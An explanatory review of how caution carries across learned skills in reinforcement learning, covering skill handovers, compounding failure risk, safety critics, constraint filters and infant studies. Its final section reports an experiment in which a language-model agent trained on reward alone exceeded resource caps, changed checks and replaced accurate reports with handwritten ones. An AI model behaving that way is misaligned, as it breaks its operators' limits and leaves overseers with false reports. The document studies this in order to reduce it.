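Suppose a robot's first skill takes it along a corridor to a doorway, and its second skill stops it before a staircase 2 metres past the doorway. The robot can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second, so from a speed of $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. The second skill was trained from starts at 1 metre per second, where the robot needs only half a metre. It would still work at 2 metres per second, where the robot needs the full 2 metres. But the first skill was trained with discounting, which rewards arriving sooner, and the robot reaches the doorway at 3 metres per second. It now needs 4.5 metres to stop, so even if it brakes as hard as it can, it goes over the top step at about 2.2 metres per second.

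Testing each skill separately would not reveal this problem. The robot never hits anything in the corridor, and it always stops in time when it starts at walking pace. At the doorway it is still in the safe set, but no skill can keep it in that set.

A start set helps only if it includes speed. If the second skill may start at any speed at the doorway, it starts at 3 metres per second and fails. Restricting it to 2 metres per second or less lets the agent tell that the skill doesn't apply, but doesn't slow the robot. The designer has to change something earlier, for example by ending the corridor skill at a lower speed or adding a third skill that takes over 2.5 metres before the doorway and slows the robot to 2 metres per second.

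### Ending where the next skill can begin

The classical remedy comes from Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*. Their skills are controllers, each with a goal $G$ and a domain $D$, the set of states from which it reaches that goal. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's domain:

$$G(\Phi_1) \subset D(\Phi_2)$$

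The designer works backwards from the controller that achieves the final goal, adding controllers that prepare for each one. While running, the robot always uses the controller closest to the final goal among those whose domains contain its current state. To make this safe, Burridge and colleagues shrink each domain until no state in it ever leads to an obstacle. If every domain is safe in this sense, so is the whole sequence.

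The test used a robot arm that bounces a ping-pong ball on a flat paddle. The arm had to catch a thrown ball, knock it over a beam and bring it to rest on the paddle. It had one skill for juggling and another for balancing the ball. A juggled ball has too much energy to balance, so a third skill, catching, runs between the two to remove the excess. The full task used 11 controllers.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model behind it is. Noise sometimes knocked the ball out of every domain, and the simulator differed so much from the real arm that the team had to use measurements to redraw the domain for crossing the beam. Most failures happened during catching, the skill they had added to make the handover work. They had estimated its domain cautiously rather than calculated it.

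Skill chaining, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, learns the start sets from experience instead, so the designer doesn't need a model of the robot. But each skill ends as soon as the agent enters the next skill's start set. The handover therefore tends to happen at the set's boundary, where the agent's prediction that the next skill will work is least certain.

### How small risks add up

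If each skill fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ skills fails with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each skill independently fails 1% of the time, a sequence of 20 skills fails 18% of the time and a sequence of 100 fails 63% of the time. The failure rate for 100 skills stays below 5% only if each skill fails no more than about once in 2,000 runs.

Real failures often share a cause. Suppose the floor is wet one day in ten, and each skill fails 10% of the time on wet days and never on dry ones. Each skill still fails 1% of the time overall, but the chain of 20 now fails on only 9% of days, because dry days are always safe. If the robot carries on after each accident, the expected number of accidents is unchanged, because it has an average of two on a wet day.

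Handovers between skills can also raise the failure rate. Suppose each skill fails 1% of the time after a clean start and 20% of the time after a sloppy one, and one in ten successful runs leaves the next skill with a sloppy start. Anyone who tests the skills separately, from clean starts, will measure a 1% failure rate for each.

| Cause of failure | 20 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| independent, 1% each | 18% | 63% |
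| wet floor, one day in ten | 9% | 10% |
| sloppy handovers | 43% | 95% |

The chance that at least one skill in a sequence fails is at most the sum of each skill's chance of failing, whatever causes the failures. But this holds only if testers measure each skill from the states in which it will start during the sequence.

### How budgets add up

Limits on harm add up even more directly. If two skills are each limited to 5 units of expected harm, running them in sequence can cause up to 10 units of expected harm, and running 20 such skills can cause up to 100. This holds whether or not the harms share a cause.

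Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on a total from limits that apply at every step. Their example of the first is that an electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. If the car makes two trips without charging, and each uses 60% of the battery, it gets stranded on the second. A speed limit applies at every step, so if both skills obey it throughout, the sequence does too.

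A designer could split a harm budget of 5 in advance, giving each skill 2.5, but that wastes whatever the first skill doesn't use. Alternatively, the agent could keep a running total and pass on the remainder. If the first skill causes 4 units of harm, the second has 1 left. The second skill can stay within that limit only if it has learned to work with different budgets, since training with a budget of 5 doesn't teach a skill to be more careful when only 1 remains.

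### Stopping halfway

Suppose a robot takes six seconds to cross a road and starts only when the next car is at least eight seconds away. This skill is safe if the robot finishes it. If a new instruction or an emergency stop halts the robot after four seconds, it will be standing in the road with a car as little as four seconds away.

Interrupting a skill before it finishes is normally useful. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent with exact values never loses expected reward by dropping an option whenever switching to another is worth more. But the guarantee applies only to what the reward includes. If the reward includes deliveries but no penalty for standing in traffic, the agent may abandon a street crossing halfway because a new order has come in.

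To make a skill safe to interrupt, the designer has to check that another skill could safely take over at every state along the way, not only at the planned end. Burridge and colleagues' method does this, since the robot can switch controllers at any bounce as long as the ball is in some controller's domain. In the road example, no skill can safely start from a standstill in the middle, so the designer could forbid interruptions until the robot reaches the far kerb.

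### Early attempts to build caution into options

*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2016) describes an early approach in which a skill's caution depends on how the task is going. The agent plays a striker in simulated football, with separate skills for moving to the ball, dribbling and shooting. Each skill has an adjustable risk setting, which for dribbling is how hard the striker kicks the ball. The agent keeps a running total of its reward and tries to maximise the probability that this total reaches a threshold within 150 steps.

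The same skills became bold or cautious depending on the score. When the striker's team was losing 0–1, it learned to kick hard and attack. It scored about 74 goals in 100 episodes and lost the ball to the goalkeeper 21 times. When its team was winning 1–0, it dribbled slowly, then stood by the ball and let the clock run down. It scored about one goal in 100 episodes and lost the ball seven times.

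That flexibility can be dangerous outside football, because an agent that has fallen behind benefits from taking risks. Suppose a delivery robot needs 10 points by the end of the day. A careful route will bring it to 9, while a reckless one has a 30% chance of bringing it to 12 and otherwise leaves it with 0. The robot takes the reckless route because only that route can reach the threshold, even though its average is much lower. Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether the agent adapted to the score and reached its threshold, but they set no limit on harm.

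Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, put the caution inside each option instead. They started from the option-critic method, in which an agent learns its options from reward, and added a penalty for unpredictability. As in Gimelfarb and colleagues' method, $\delta$ is the error in the agent's forecast that one step reveals, though here the forecast is of reward. The agent maximises

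$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\,\delta^2\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the first state, $\omega_0$ the first option and $\psi$ the strength of the penalty.

In a grid of four rooms, some slippery squares gave a random reward between −15 and 15, averaging 0, the same as ordinary squares. Without the penalty, the agent took the shortest path across the slippery squares. With the penalty at $\psi = 0.05$, it went around them, and its returns varied less.

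Jain and colleagues also tried the method on balancing a pole and on three Atari games, where they measured the score rather than any harm. The right strength varied a great deal:

| Penalty strength $\psi$ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

A penalty strength of 0.25 worked best for balancing the pole but ruined the agent's play in Q*bert. Like the weight given to harm, this penalty has to be set again for each task.

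The method also leaves the handover problem unsolved. It assumes that every option can start in any state and handles its own safety. The penalty doesn't affect when an option stops, so an option can learn only from the reward to stop in a state that suits the next one. Jain and colleagues suggest restricted start sets as future work.

### Constraints that travel with the skill

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses start sets and gives each skill its own safety constraints. The method controls many vehicles at once. For each vehicle, a high-level policy chooses a skill, and a low-level controller carries it out within that skill's constraints.

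Each constraint uses a control barrier function $b(s)$, which is positive or zero in safe states. For example, $b$ could be the gap to the car in front minus the smallest gap allowed. At every step, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

$$\dot{b}(s) + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A large gap may therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a gap at the minimum not at all. These constraints also help with interruptions. A skill ends when it reaches its end set or runs out of time, but because the constraints apply throughout, a vehicle that runs out of time should still be at a safe distance from the others.

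The safety guarantee assumes that each constraint holds when it first applies, so it doesn't cover cases where another car has just cut in and left too small a gap. It also assumes that the controller always has some action that satisfies all the constraints.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with five road layouts and 15 to 40 vehicles. They counted a vehicle as successful if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The method's success rate was 97% to 99%, while the best competing method's ranged from 11% to 85% depending on the layout. On a road with a bottleneck, making the best competitor's safety penalties ten times as large lowered its success rate from 75% to about 66%.

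In another test, skills trained at an intersection were reused on a merging road and a roundabout with a newly trained high-level policy. They had a 96% success rate on both, compared with 99% for skills trained on those roads. The vehicles' caution carried over well, probably because it took the form of constraints such as minimum distances, which mean the same thing on any road.

### Safe subgoals and safe ways of reaching them

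Barrier functions require a model of how the vehicle moves. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn its model instead. Their high-level policy sets a subgoal a short distance ahead rather than choosing from a list of skills, and a low-level policy tries to reach it.

The method, called ITES, checks safety at both levels. At the high level, one network estimates whether a subgoal is in a safe place. Another estimates the total cost of going there and continuing to the end of the episode, and a Lagrange multiplier sets how much weight that cost gets. At the low level, the agent uses a learned world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. During training, it simulates following its policy for a random number of steps and lowers the policy's score if the resulting state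 looks dangerous.

The experiments tested ITES on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes, where each step too close to a wall added 1 penalty point, and on a robot arm that had to push an object past a forbidden area.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 | 200 |
| pushing an object | 42% | 12.8 | 25 |

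Most methods without a hierarchy failed completely. Some had very low costs, but only because the robot stayed where it was. The best of them reached the goal of the C-shaped maze in 38% of runs, with a cost of 83.6.

The average costs are within the limits, but there is still a good deal of risk. In the C-shaped maze, the cost varied by 17.3 around its average of 15.2. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average would have a smaller standard deviation. The W-shaped maze has a generous limit, which lets the robot spend 200 of its 500 steps in the danger zone.

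Gorbov and colleagues also removed the safety checks from each level in turn. The high-level checks reduced the safety cost substantially. Without the low-level checks, the cost varied more from run to run, because the robot could break the limit on its way to a safe subgoal, for instance by accelerating too hard. A safe subgoal is therefore not enough, just as a doorway was not enough for the robot in the corridor.

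### What the chooser can undo

In all these systems, something decides which skill runs next, and a poor choice can undo the caution built into the skills. Ahmad and colleagues measured this by replacing their trained high-level policy with one that picked skills at random. The skills kept all their constraints, but the success rate fell on every layout, from 99% to 94% on the merging road and from 99% to 65% at the bottleneck. The results don't separate crashes from timeouts, so some of these failures may have been vehicles that got stuck and ran out of time.

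Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, try to improve the chooser itself. They give the example of a car that speeds up towards a green light. Each moment of acceleration looks safe, but if the light turns red, the car can't stop in time. Their agent therefore estimates the safety of a whole option $o$ before starting it:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

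Here $T$ is the number of steps until the option ends. The product assumes that the risks at each step are independent once the path is known. The agent learns the estimate from experience. It multiplies its probability of choosing each option by that option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In a simulated city, each option took the agent to the next junction in one direction, and the agent had to avoid pedestrians and a military zone. On the larger map, an agent that learned the estimates during training broke the rules 83% less often than one with a Lagrange multiplier. An agent with estimates learned in advance almost never broke them. On a smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move, as if it had momentum. Learning the estimates during training and in advance reduced violations there by 75% and 98%, respectively, compared with checking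 only one step ahead.

The method makes dangerous options less likely but rules them out only if their estimated safety is zero. Suppose the chooser would pick a dangerous option 99% of the time, and that option has a 10% chance of being safe, while the alternative is certain to be safe. After the adjustment, the agent still picks the dangerous option 91% of the time. The safety estimate alone doesn't correct the chooser's preference, though training can.

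The product also covers only the steps up to the end of the option. The corridor skill from the start of this section would get a perfect score, because nothing goes wrong before the doorway. To reflect this problem, the estimate would have to include the skills that follow, so it would depend on what the chooser does next.

Even a careful skill can be dangerous if the agent uses it in the wrong place. Ascari and colleagues let the agent choose any skill in any state, and their safety rules count stopping as safe everywhere. That may be reasonable in their simulated city, but a robot following the same rule could stop halfway across a road, in the path of a car.

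## Can a sense of danger be learned once and used by every new skill?

Caution built into a skill protects an agent only while it is using that skill, and only if it uses it in the right place. Several research groups have therefore stored caution separately, so that the agent learns once what is dangerous and applies this knowledge to whatever it does next. In simulations, this has clearly reduced accidents in new tasks that resemble the old ones. It is less reliable when a new skill behaves very differently, because the danger of an action depends partly on what the agent does afterwards.

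### A critic that predicts failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a network called a safety critic, which estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action now. The designer has to define failure but not its causes. An indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$ is 1 if the robot has fallen over or dropped its object and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the run. The estimate obeys the same kind of recursion as an ordinary value, with failure in place of reward:

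$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy takes there. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ gives distant failures less weight. The task's reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent can keep the critic when the reward changes.

The critic needs examples of failures, so the agent first practises an easier task somewhere failures do little harm, such as a simulator. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on runs in which it already blocks the riskiest actions. If it learned from everything the agent did, including its clumsy first attempts, it would rate a careful step as dangerous because reckless steps had followed it. During practice, the agent also favours actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold for blocking, where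 the critic's mistakes matter most.

In the new task, the policy proposes several actions and the agent discards those with a risk above a threshold $\epsilon$, by default 0.1. Suppose the policy would choose among three strides with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the critic estimates their risks at 0.02, 0.08 and 0.3. The agent discards the third stride and chooses the others with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Because the agent uses the critic only to discard actions, not to rank the rest, it still prefers the riskier of the two. If every proposed action is above the threshold, the agent takes the least risky one. The policy also learns from the new reward, with a Lagrange multiplier penalising it for proposing risky actions.

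### Navigation, walking and turning a cube

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the critic in three simulations. In the first, an agent with slightly random movements could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell into the lava only 1% of the time while learning. The threshold controlled how much risk it took. It went round the pits at 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

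A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time during this second stage, roughly a third as often as without it. The critic also made learning faster and steadier, since a fall ends the run and the robot gets no further reward from it.

The hardest test used a five-fingered hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method. But a hand without the critic became better at turning the cube, even though it dropped it more often, so the critic was too cautious for this task.

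All three results cover the learning process as well as the finished policy, which is valuable because hundreds of falls could damage a real robot. However, the walking and cube tasks were harder versions of what the agent had practised, with the same body and the same kind of failure, so they don't show whether a critic trained on walking would help a robot climb a ladder.

### Risk depends on what comes next

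A safety critic estimates the risk of an action, assuming that a particular policy takes over afterwards. Suppose each step along a ledge carries a 5% chance of falling. During training, the robot always stepped back to safe ground after one step, so the critic gives a step on the ledge a risk of at most 0.05. A new delivery skill follows the ledge for 20 steps. The critic only blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so it allows every step, even though the robot has a 64% chance of falling along the way.

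Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries in the new task keeps its discounted risk of failure below the threshold, but the proof's assumptions rule out this ledge. They assume that any action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$, which excludes small risks like 5%. They also assume that the critic's estimates are exact, that a safe action always exists, and that the practice runs covered every state and action the agent will meet in the new task. They don't make these assumptions in the experiments.

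The assumption about coverage is the hardest to meet, because people often teach a robot a new skill so that it can reach new states. The network still produces a number in those states, but nothing marks it as a guess. Srinivasan and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The discount also makes the critic miss dangers further ahead. With their default of 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen in six steps has a score of $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$, which is high enough for the agent to avoid it, but at seven steps the score is only 0.08 and the agent carries on. The robot that runs down a corridor towards a staircase at 3 metres per second needs three seconds to stop. If it makes ten decisions a second, the critic starts blocking actions only 0.6 seconds before the fall. A discount of about 0.93 would give enough warning, but the critic would then have to predict 30 steps of behaviour instead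 of six, so its estimate would depend even more on the old policy.

### Infants at the edge of a gap

Human caution can also be specific to one way of moving. In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) placed 19 nine-month-old infants at the edge of an adjustable gap, up to 90 cm wide and 76 cm deep, with a toy on the far side and an experimenter ready to catch them. On average, they had been sitting for 104 days but crawling for only 45. She first measured how wide a gap each infant could manage in each posture, then offered wider ones. On these risky gaps, the infants fell in 19% of trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six tried every gap when crawling, even the widest. The infants learned little from falling, and tried the same gap again on 88% of the trials that immediately followed a fall. A second experiment with 17 infants gave the same results. Kretch and Adolph extended the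 work to walking in 2013, with a real drop of up to 90 cm. According to the Society for Research in Child Development, experienced crawlers refused drops that were too large for them, but novice walkers tried to walk over even the highest one.

Later experiments suggest instead that infants' caution does carry over from crawling to walking. Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour*, tested 102 infants at a 75 cm drop and at the edge of a tub of water. Among the 44 who could walk, those with more crawling experience were more likely to avoid falling, while walking experience made no clear difference. The same group then followed 25 infants from crawling to walking in *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking* (2021), and reported that the infants avoided both edges as experienced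 crawlers and behaved no differently as new walkers. Whether caution carries over to a new posture is still in dispute, and differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Adolph gave each infant dozens of trials with an adult close by, whereas Burnay and colleagues used a harness and tested each infant once per edge on each visit.

### Learning to be safe before there is a task

Learning a sense of danger without any task is one way to make it less dependent on an old task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy called the guide in a simulator or laboratory, where it receives signals about harm but no reward for reaching a goal. To keep it from standing still, they reward it for the distance it moves at each step. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help.

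The guide's safety carries over under three conditions. Both tasks must have the same actions. The limit on harm in the new task, $d_{\text{new}}$, must be no stricter than the old one, $d_{\text{old}}$. And there must be a mapping $\Xi$ from new states to old ones that keeps everything relevant to harm. The guide's expected cost $K$ is then the same in both tasks:

$$K_{\text{new}}(s,a) = K_{\text{old}}(\Xi(s),a) \ \le\ d_{\text{old}} \ \le\ d_{\text{new}}$$

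For example, a guide that detects only its own position and a threat's can avoid the threat wherever the goal is. But it can't reach the goal, because its state doesn't include the goal. Reaching it therefore requires a student, which the theorem doesn't cover.

To protect the student, Yang and colleagues give it a bonus for acting like the guide. The bonus grows when the student is unsafe and shrinks when it is safe. They also let the guide take over. In the version that worked best, the student acts until the first unsafe contact, then the guide controls the robot for the rest of the run.

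The tests used three simulated navigation environments, with ten training runs in each. Only two methods stayed within the limit throughout training: this one, and one with access to an expert that had already learned the target task. Agents that started from a safe, pre-trained policy and continued training were no safer for it, and sometimes did worse. Training was safe when the guide chose every action, but the student never learned a good, safe policy of its own. A student that chose every action itself exceeded the limit early on.

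A takeover after the first unsafe contact works when the safety limit allows several small bumps per run. It doesn't work near a staircase, where even the first fall must be prevented. Yang and colleagues also warn that the guide may not help if the source of harm changes between tasks.

### Measuring the distance to danger

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) try to describe danger as a property of the state. For each state, their network estimates how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is. It gives a probability for each range of distances up to a horizon (80 steps in the navigation tasks) and for staying safe throughout. The network learns from recent runs of many successive policies, not just the current one. The agent receives these probabilities as an additional input, and nothing blocks its actions.

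Telling an agent how far it is from danger can make it bolder as well as safer. On a small grid island surrounded by water, an ordinary agent fell in a few times, came to treat every square as dangerous, and ended up moving back and forth near the start. An agent that received its true distance from the water explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the network in a simulation where a robot must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects. They then used it in a second task, where the robot only has to reach a goal among hazards. They compared three versions:

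- With the network frozen after the button task, the agent learned the goal task faster and met the limit on harm sooner than an agent without the network.
- With a new network trained only on the goal task, the agent did better in the end than with the frozen one, because the two tasks have dangers in different places.
- With the old network and further training on the goal task, the agent did about as well in the end as with the new one, and met the limit sooner.

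The old knowledge was therefore a good starting point but not a finished product. Mani and colleagues show these results as learning curves. Their exact figures are for agents that learned each task from scratch, with and without the forecasts, using Constrained Policy Optimization:

| Task | Forecasts of danger | Final return | Cost per 100 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | no | 6.25 | 1.61 |
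| goal | yes | 11.63 | 1.49 |
| buttons | no | 0.91 | 1.64 |
| buttons | yes | 2.21 | 1.53 |

The forecasts roughly doubled the return but cut the cost by only about 7%. On these tasks, they mainly helped the agent do its job without causing more harm.

Mani and colleagues also tried giving the agent a single number, the probability of failure under the current policy, which is close to what a safety critic predicts. This didn't improve its performance. A distribution of distances to danger from the current policy's runs did, and one from many policies' runs helped more. But the distance to danger depends on the policy as well as the state. A staircase 4 metres away may be 40 steps away for a slow walker and 13 for a runner, and the network can only learn from the policies in its training data. Mani and colleagues discard old runs because data from very different policies can mislead the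 current one. The network can also miss dangers beyond its horizon. In their example, the entrance to a long one-way track looks safe because the unsafe place at its end is so many steps away.

### Filters built from known constraints

A safety filter doesn't have to be learned if engineers can write the danger as a formula. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter to general robot policies, which learn from demonstrations of many tasks and follow instructions in ordinary language. The filter uses an existing method, ATACOM, and works with any policy without retraining it.

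The filter needs the robot's current state and a model of how actions change it, $\dot{s} = f(s) + G(s)a$. It also needs every danger written as a smooth function $g(s)$ that is zero or negative in safe states. For a robot arm, engineers usually know the model and can easily write joint and workspace limits. For obstacles, Tölle and colleagues use several depth cameras to locate each object and put a box around it. They cover the arm with imaginary spheres and require each sphere to stay outside each box. But in their experiments, they drew the boxes themselves to make sure the boxes were reliable.

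The filter then turns the policy's action $a$ into a safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a$$

The matrix $B(s)$ reshapes the action so that it follows the boundary of the safe set instead of crossing it. Near a table, for instance, it can turn a downward push into a slide along the surface. The term $a_{\text{drift}}$ compensates for movement that happens without any action, and $a_{\text{err}}$ brings the robot back if a disturbance pushes it over the boundary. The general policy produces about 15 actions a second, which may be too slow to prevent a collision, so the filter recalculates its correction 60 times a second.

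The most demanding test was air hockey, in which a robot arm had to hit a puck into a goal without crashing into the table or exceeding its joint limits. Tölle and colleagues trained a general policy called Octo on 500 demonstrations and ran 500 simulated episodes at each of several stages of training. The robot broke none of the constraints when it used the filter, but broke them badly at every stage without it, even though all the demonstrations were safe. It scored about equally often either way.

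The group had already tried this on a physical robot in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025). The filtered robot again stayed within its constraints. The unfiltered robot broke them by larger margins as training went on, and it also scored less often. A policy that imitates careful behaviour can therefore become more dangerous with more training.

The filter slowed the work only slightly. In the longer paper, Tölle and colleagues had another arm pick up fruit and balls and put them in a box, using a general policy called π0. The arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without the filter, but every run was safe with it. The average time for a successful run rose from 23 to 25 seconds. The easiest task got quicker, because the arm no longer hit the table and could grasp the fruit better. On the hardest task, with up to three obstacles, the filter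 lowered the success rate.

### What a critic and a filter each miss

The staircase shows the main advantage of a known constraint. The robot in the corridor needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$, so an engineer can require

$$g(s) = \frac{v^2}{2} - x \ \le\ 0$$

where $x$ is the distance to the top step. At 3 metres per second, a filter with this constraint makes the robot brake 4.5 metres before the stairs, whichever skill is running. The formula doesn't depend on what any earlier policy used to do. It depends only on how hard the robot can brake, which stays the same when the robot learns a new skill. It does change if the robot picks up a heavy load or the floor gets wet, and then the filter brakes too late unless someone updates the model.

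The guarantee covers only the constraint as written. If an engineer forgets about speed and requires only $x \ge 0$, the filter works as specified but doesn't prevent the fall.

Many dangers are hard to express as a formula. For example, it is hard to specify which combinations of finger positions will let a cube slip, but easy to see that it has fallen. A critic can be trained from that observation alone, so it can cover dangers its designers don't understand. However, the agent must first cause the failure, probably many times, somewhere that it does no harm. For a collision with a person, engineers would have to rely on a simulator or on records of past accidents.

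Critics and filters also fail in different ways. In an unfamiliar state, a critic may overestimate or underestimate danger by any amount. When it overestimates danger, it slows the agent down or stops it from learning, as with the cube. Mani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested another method that blocks actions with a safety critic. It kept harm lower than its competitor did but performed worse at the task. A filter is exact about the dangers on its list but does nothing about others, so if the cameras miss a glass vase, the arm can hit it at full speed.

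Even a filter isn't entirely independent of the task. An arm that has to pick up a tennis ball must be able to touch it, so the ball can't be on the filter's list of obstacles. If the next instruction is to pick up the can beside it, the ball has to replace the can on that list. A person or another program must update the list each time the robot switches skills, and a mistake would remove the protection even if the filter itself hadn't changed.

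## Do language models carry caution from one trained skill to another?

In experiments, caution that language models learned on one kind of task has carried over to others, though often only in part. Refusals learned in conversation are much less reliable once a model controls tools or a robot, and even harmless training can weaken them. Language models usually hold their skills and their caution in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so further training can change both. By contrast, a filter on a robot arm sits outside the policy, so learning a new skill doesn't change the filter.

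### When breaking a rule pays

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on simulated office work. In the resource tasks, the model must allocate a budget or finish a set of computing jobs. It can do the jobs on its own machine or send requests to an outside service. The instructions cap the number of requests, but the tools let the model exceed the cap, and more finished jobs earn more reward. In the reporting tasks, the model must repair software and publish a report that the software passes its checks. The reward depends on the report, so the model can also score well by changing the checks or publishing an old report.

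Each of these tasks has a permitted route that reaches the basic goal and a rule-breaking route that earns more than any permitted route can. Shen confirmed both by running example routes and calculating an upper limit on what permitted routes could earn.

An agent that learns from this reward alone has a reason to break the rules. To remove it, Shen subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any run in which the agent broke a rule. Let $V_c$ be the reward of the best permitted route and $V_s$ that of the best rule-breaking one. The permitted route scores higher only if

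$$V_c > V_s - \lambda, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > V_s - V_c$$

In a billing task, for instance, the best permitted route earns 0.87 and a rule-breaking route earns 0.91, so the penalty must be greater than 0.04 for the permitted route to score higher. Shen used a penalty of 1, which is ample when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As on the option keyboard, the same penalty would be too small in a task where breaking the rule earned two extra points. The penalty also applies only once per run, so an agent that has broken one rule receives no further penalty for breaking another.

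Shen then tested the model on new computing jobs, with either a tight or a generous cap on requests. A run counted as a safe completion if the agent finished the task without breaking any rules.

| Model | Broke a rule (tight cap) | Safe completion (tight cap) | Work done (tight cap) | Work done (generous cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 27.1% | 72.9% | 0.675 | 0.834 |
| trained on reward alone | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.908 | 0.999 |
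| trained with the penalty | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0.689 | 0.965 |

The penalty-trained model adjusted its caution to the instructions rather than simply becoming timid. When the cap was generous, it went beyond the tight cap in 45 of 48 runs without breaking a rule, compared with 33 for the original model. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under the tight cap and 17 under the generous one. Nothing subtracted points during these tests, so the caution had to come from the model's weights and resembles a habit.

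### From resource limits to changing rules

To test whether this caution carries over, Shen gave the same models a different kind of task. The agent has to finish some computations, correct a file and publish the result with a valid report and an approval. Partway through, the file's owner changes the checking rule, so the old report is no longer valid even though the file is still correct. A later review also changes the terms of the approval. A careful agent renews the report and the approval before publishing.

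None of the models had trained on these tasks. On 32 new ones, with two runs each, the model trained with the penalty on resource tasks reached 89.1% safe completion, compared with 67.2% for the original model and 53.1% for the model trained on reward alone. Of the 36-point gap between the two trained models, 22 points are an improvement on the original and 14 are a decline caused by reward-only training. All three models did the work itself perfectly.

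Shen also changed the setting, and in another test added permissions that the owner withdraws and later grants again:

| New tasks | Original | Reward alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| changing rules | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| changing rules and permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| warehouse setting | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| financial setting | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| manufacturing setting | 58% | 35% | 83% |
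| public services setting | 27% | 33% | 46% |

The last four rows use the same 24 underlying tasks, with different descriptions and tool names. The penalty-trained model did better than the original in all four, but its safe completion rate ranged from 46% to 88%. An agent's caution on a familiar-looking task may therefore poorly predict what it will do when the same task is described differently.

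Caution also carried over from reporting to resources, but the evidence is weaker. Shen trained models only on software repair and reporting, then tested them on 32 new budget tasks. Violations that earned more than any permitted route occurred in 45.2% of runs after reward-only training, 27.4% after training with the penalty, and 32.3% with the original model. The penalty-trained model therefore had only three fewer such runs out of 62 than the original, and the number of runs with any violation was 39 for both. In this test, the penalty mostly prevented the increase in violations seen after reward-only training and added little caution of its own.

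### Rule-breaking carries over too

Reward-only training reduced safe completion on the changing-rules tasks from 67.2% to 53.1%, so what the model had learned about exceeding resource limits apparently affected how it treated reports and approvals. In the other direction, learning to exploit reports raised profitable violations on budget tasks from 32.3% to 45.2%. However, the reward-only model did slightly better than the original in the public services setting and in the tasks with changing permissions.

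Shen's other examples are suggestive but rest on few cases. On a type of software task left out of training, violations rose from none to two in 24 runs. In one violation, the agent repaired every component, ran the checks, and then replaced the accurate reports with handwritten ones, which the rules forbade. Shen could not show that either violation earned extra reward. On 25 games chosen as illustrations from an outside benchmark, the share of runs flagged for exploiting a flaw rose from 32% to 68%.

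Language models can learn to break rules even when only a quarter of their training tasks reward it. With that mix, profitable violations reached 97.9% of runs on tightly capped computing jobs after 128 training updates.

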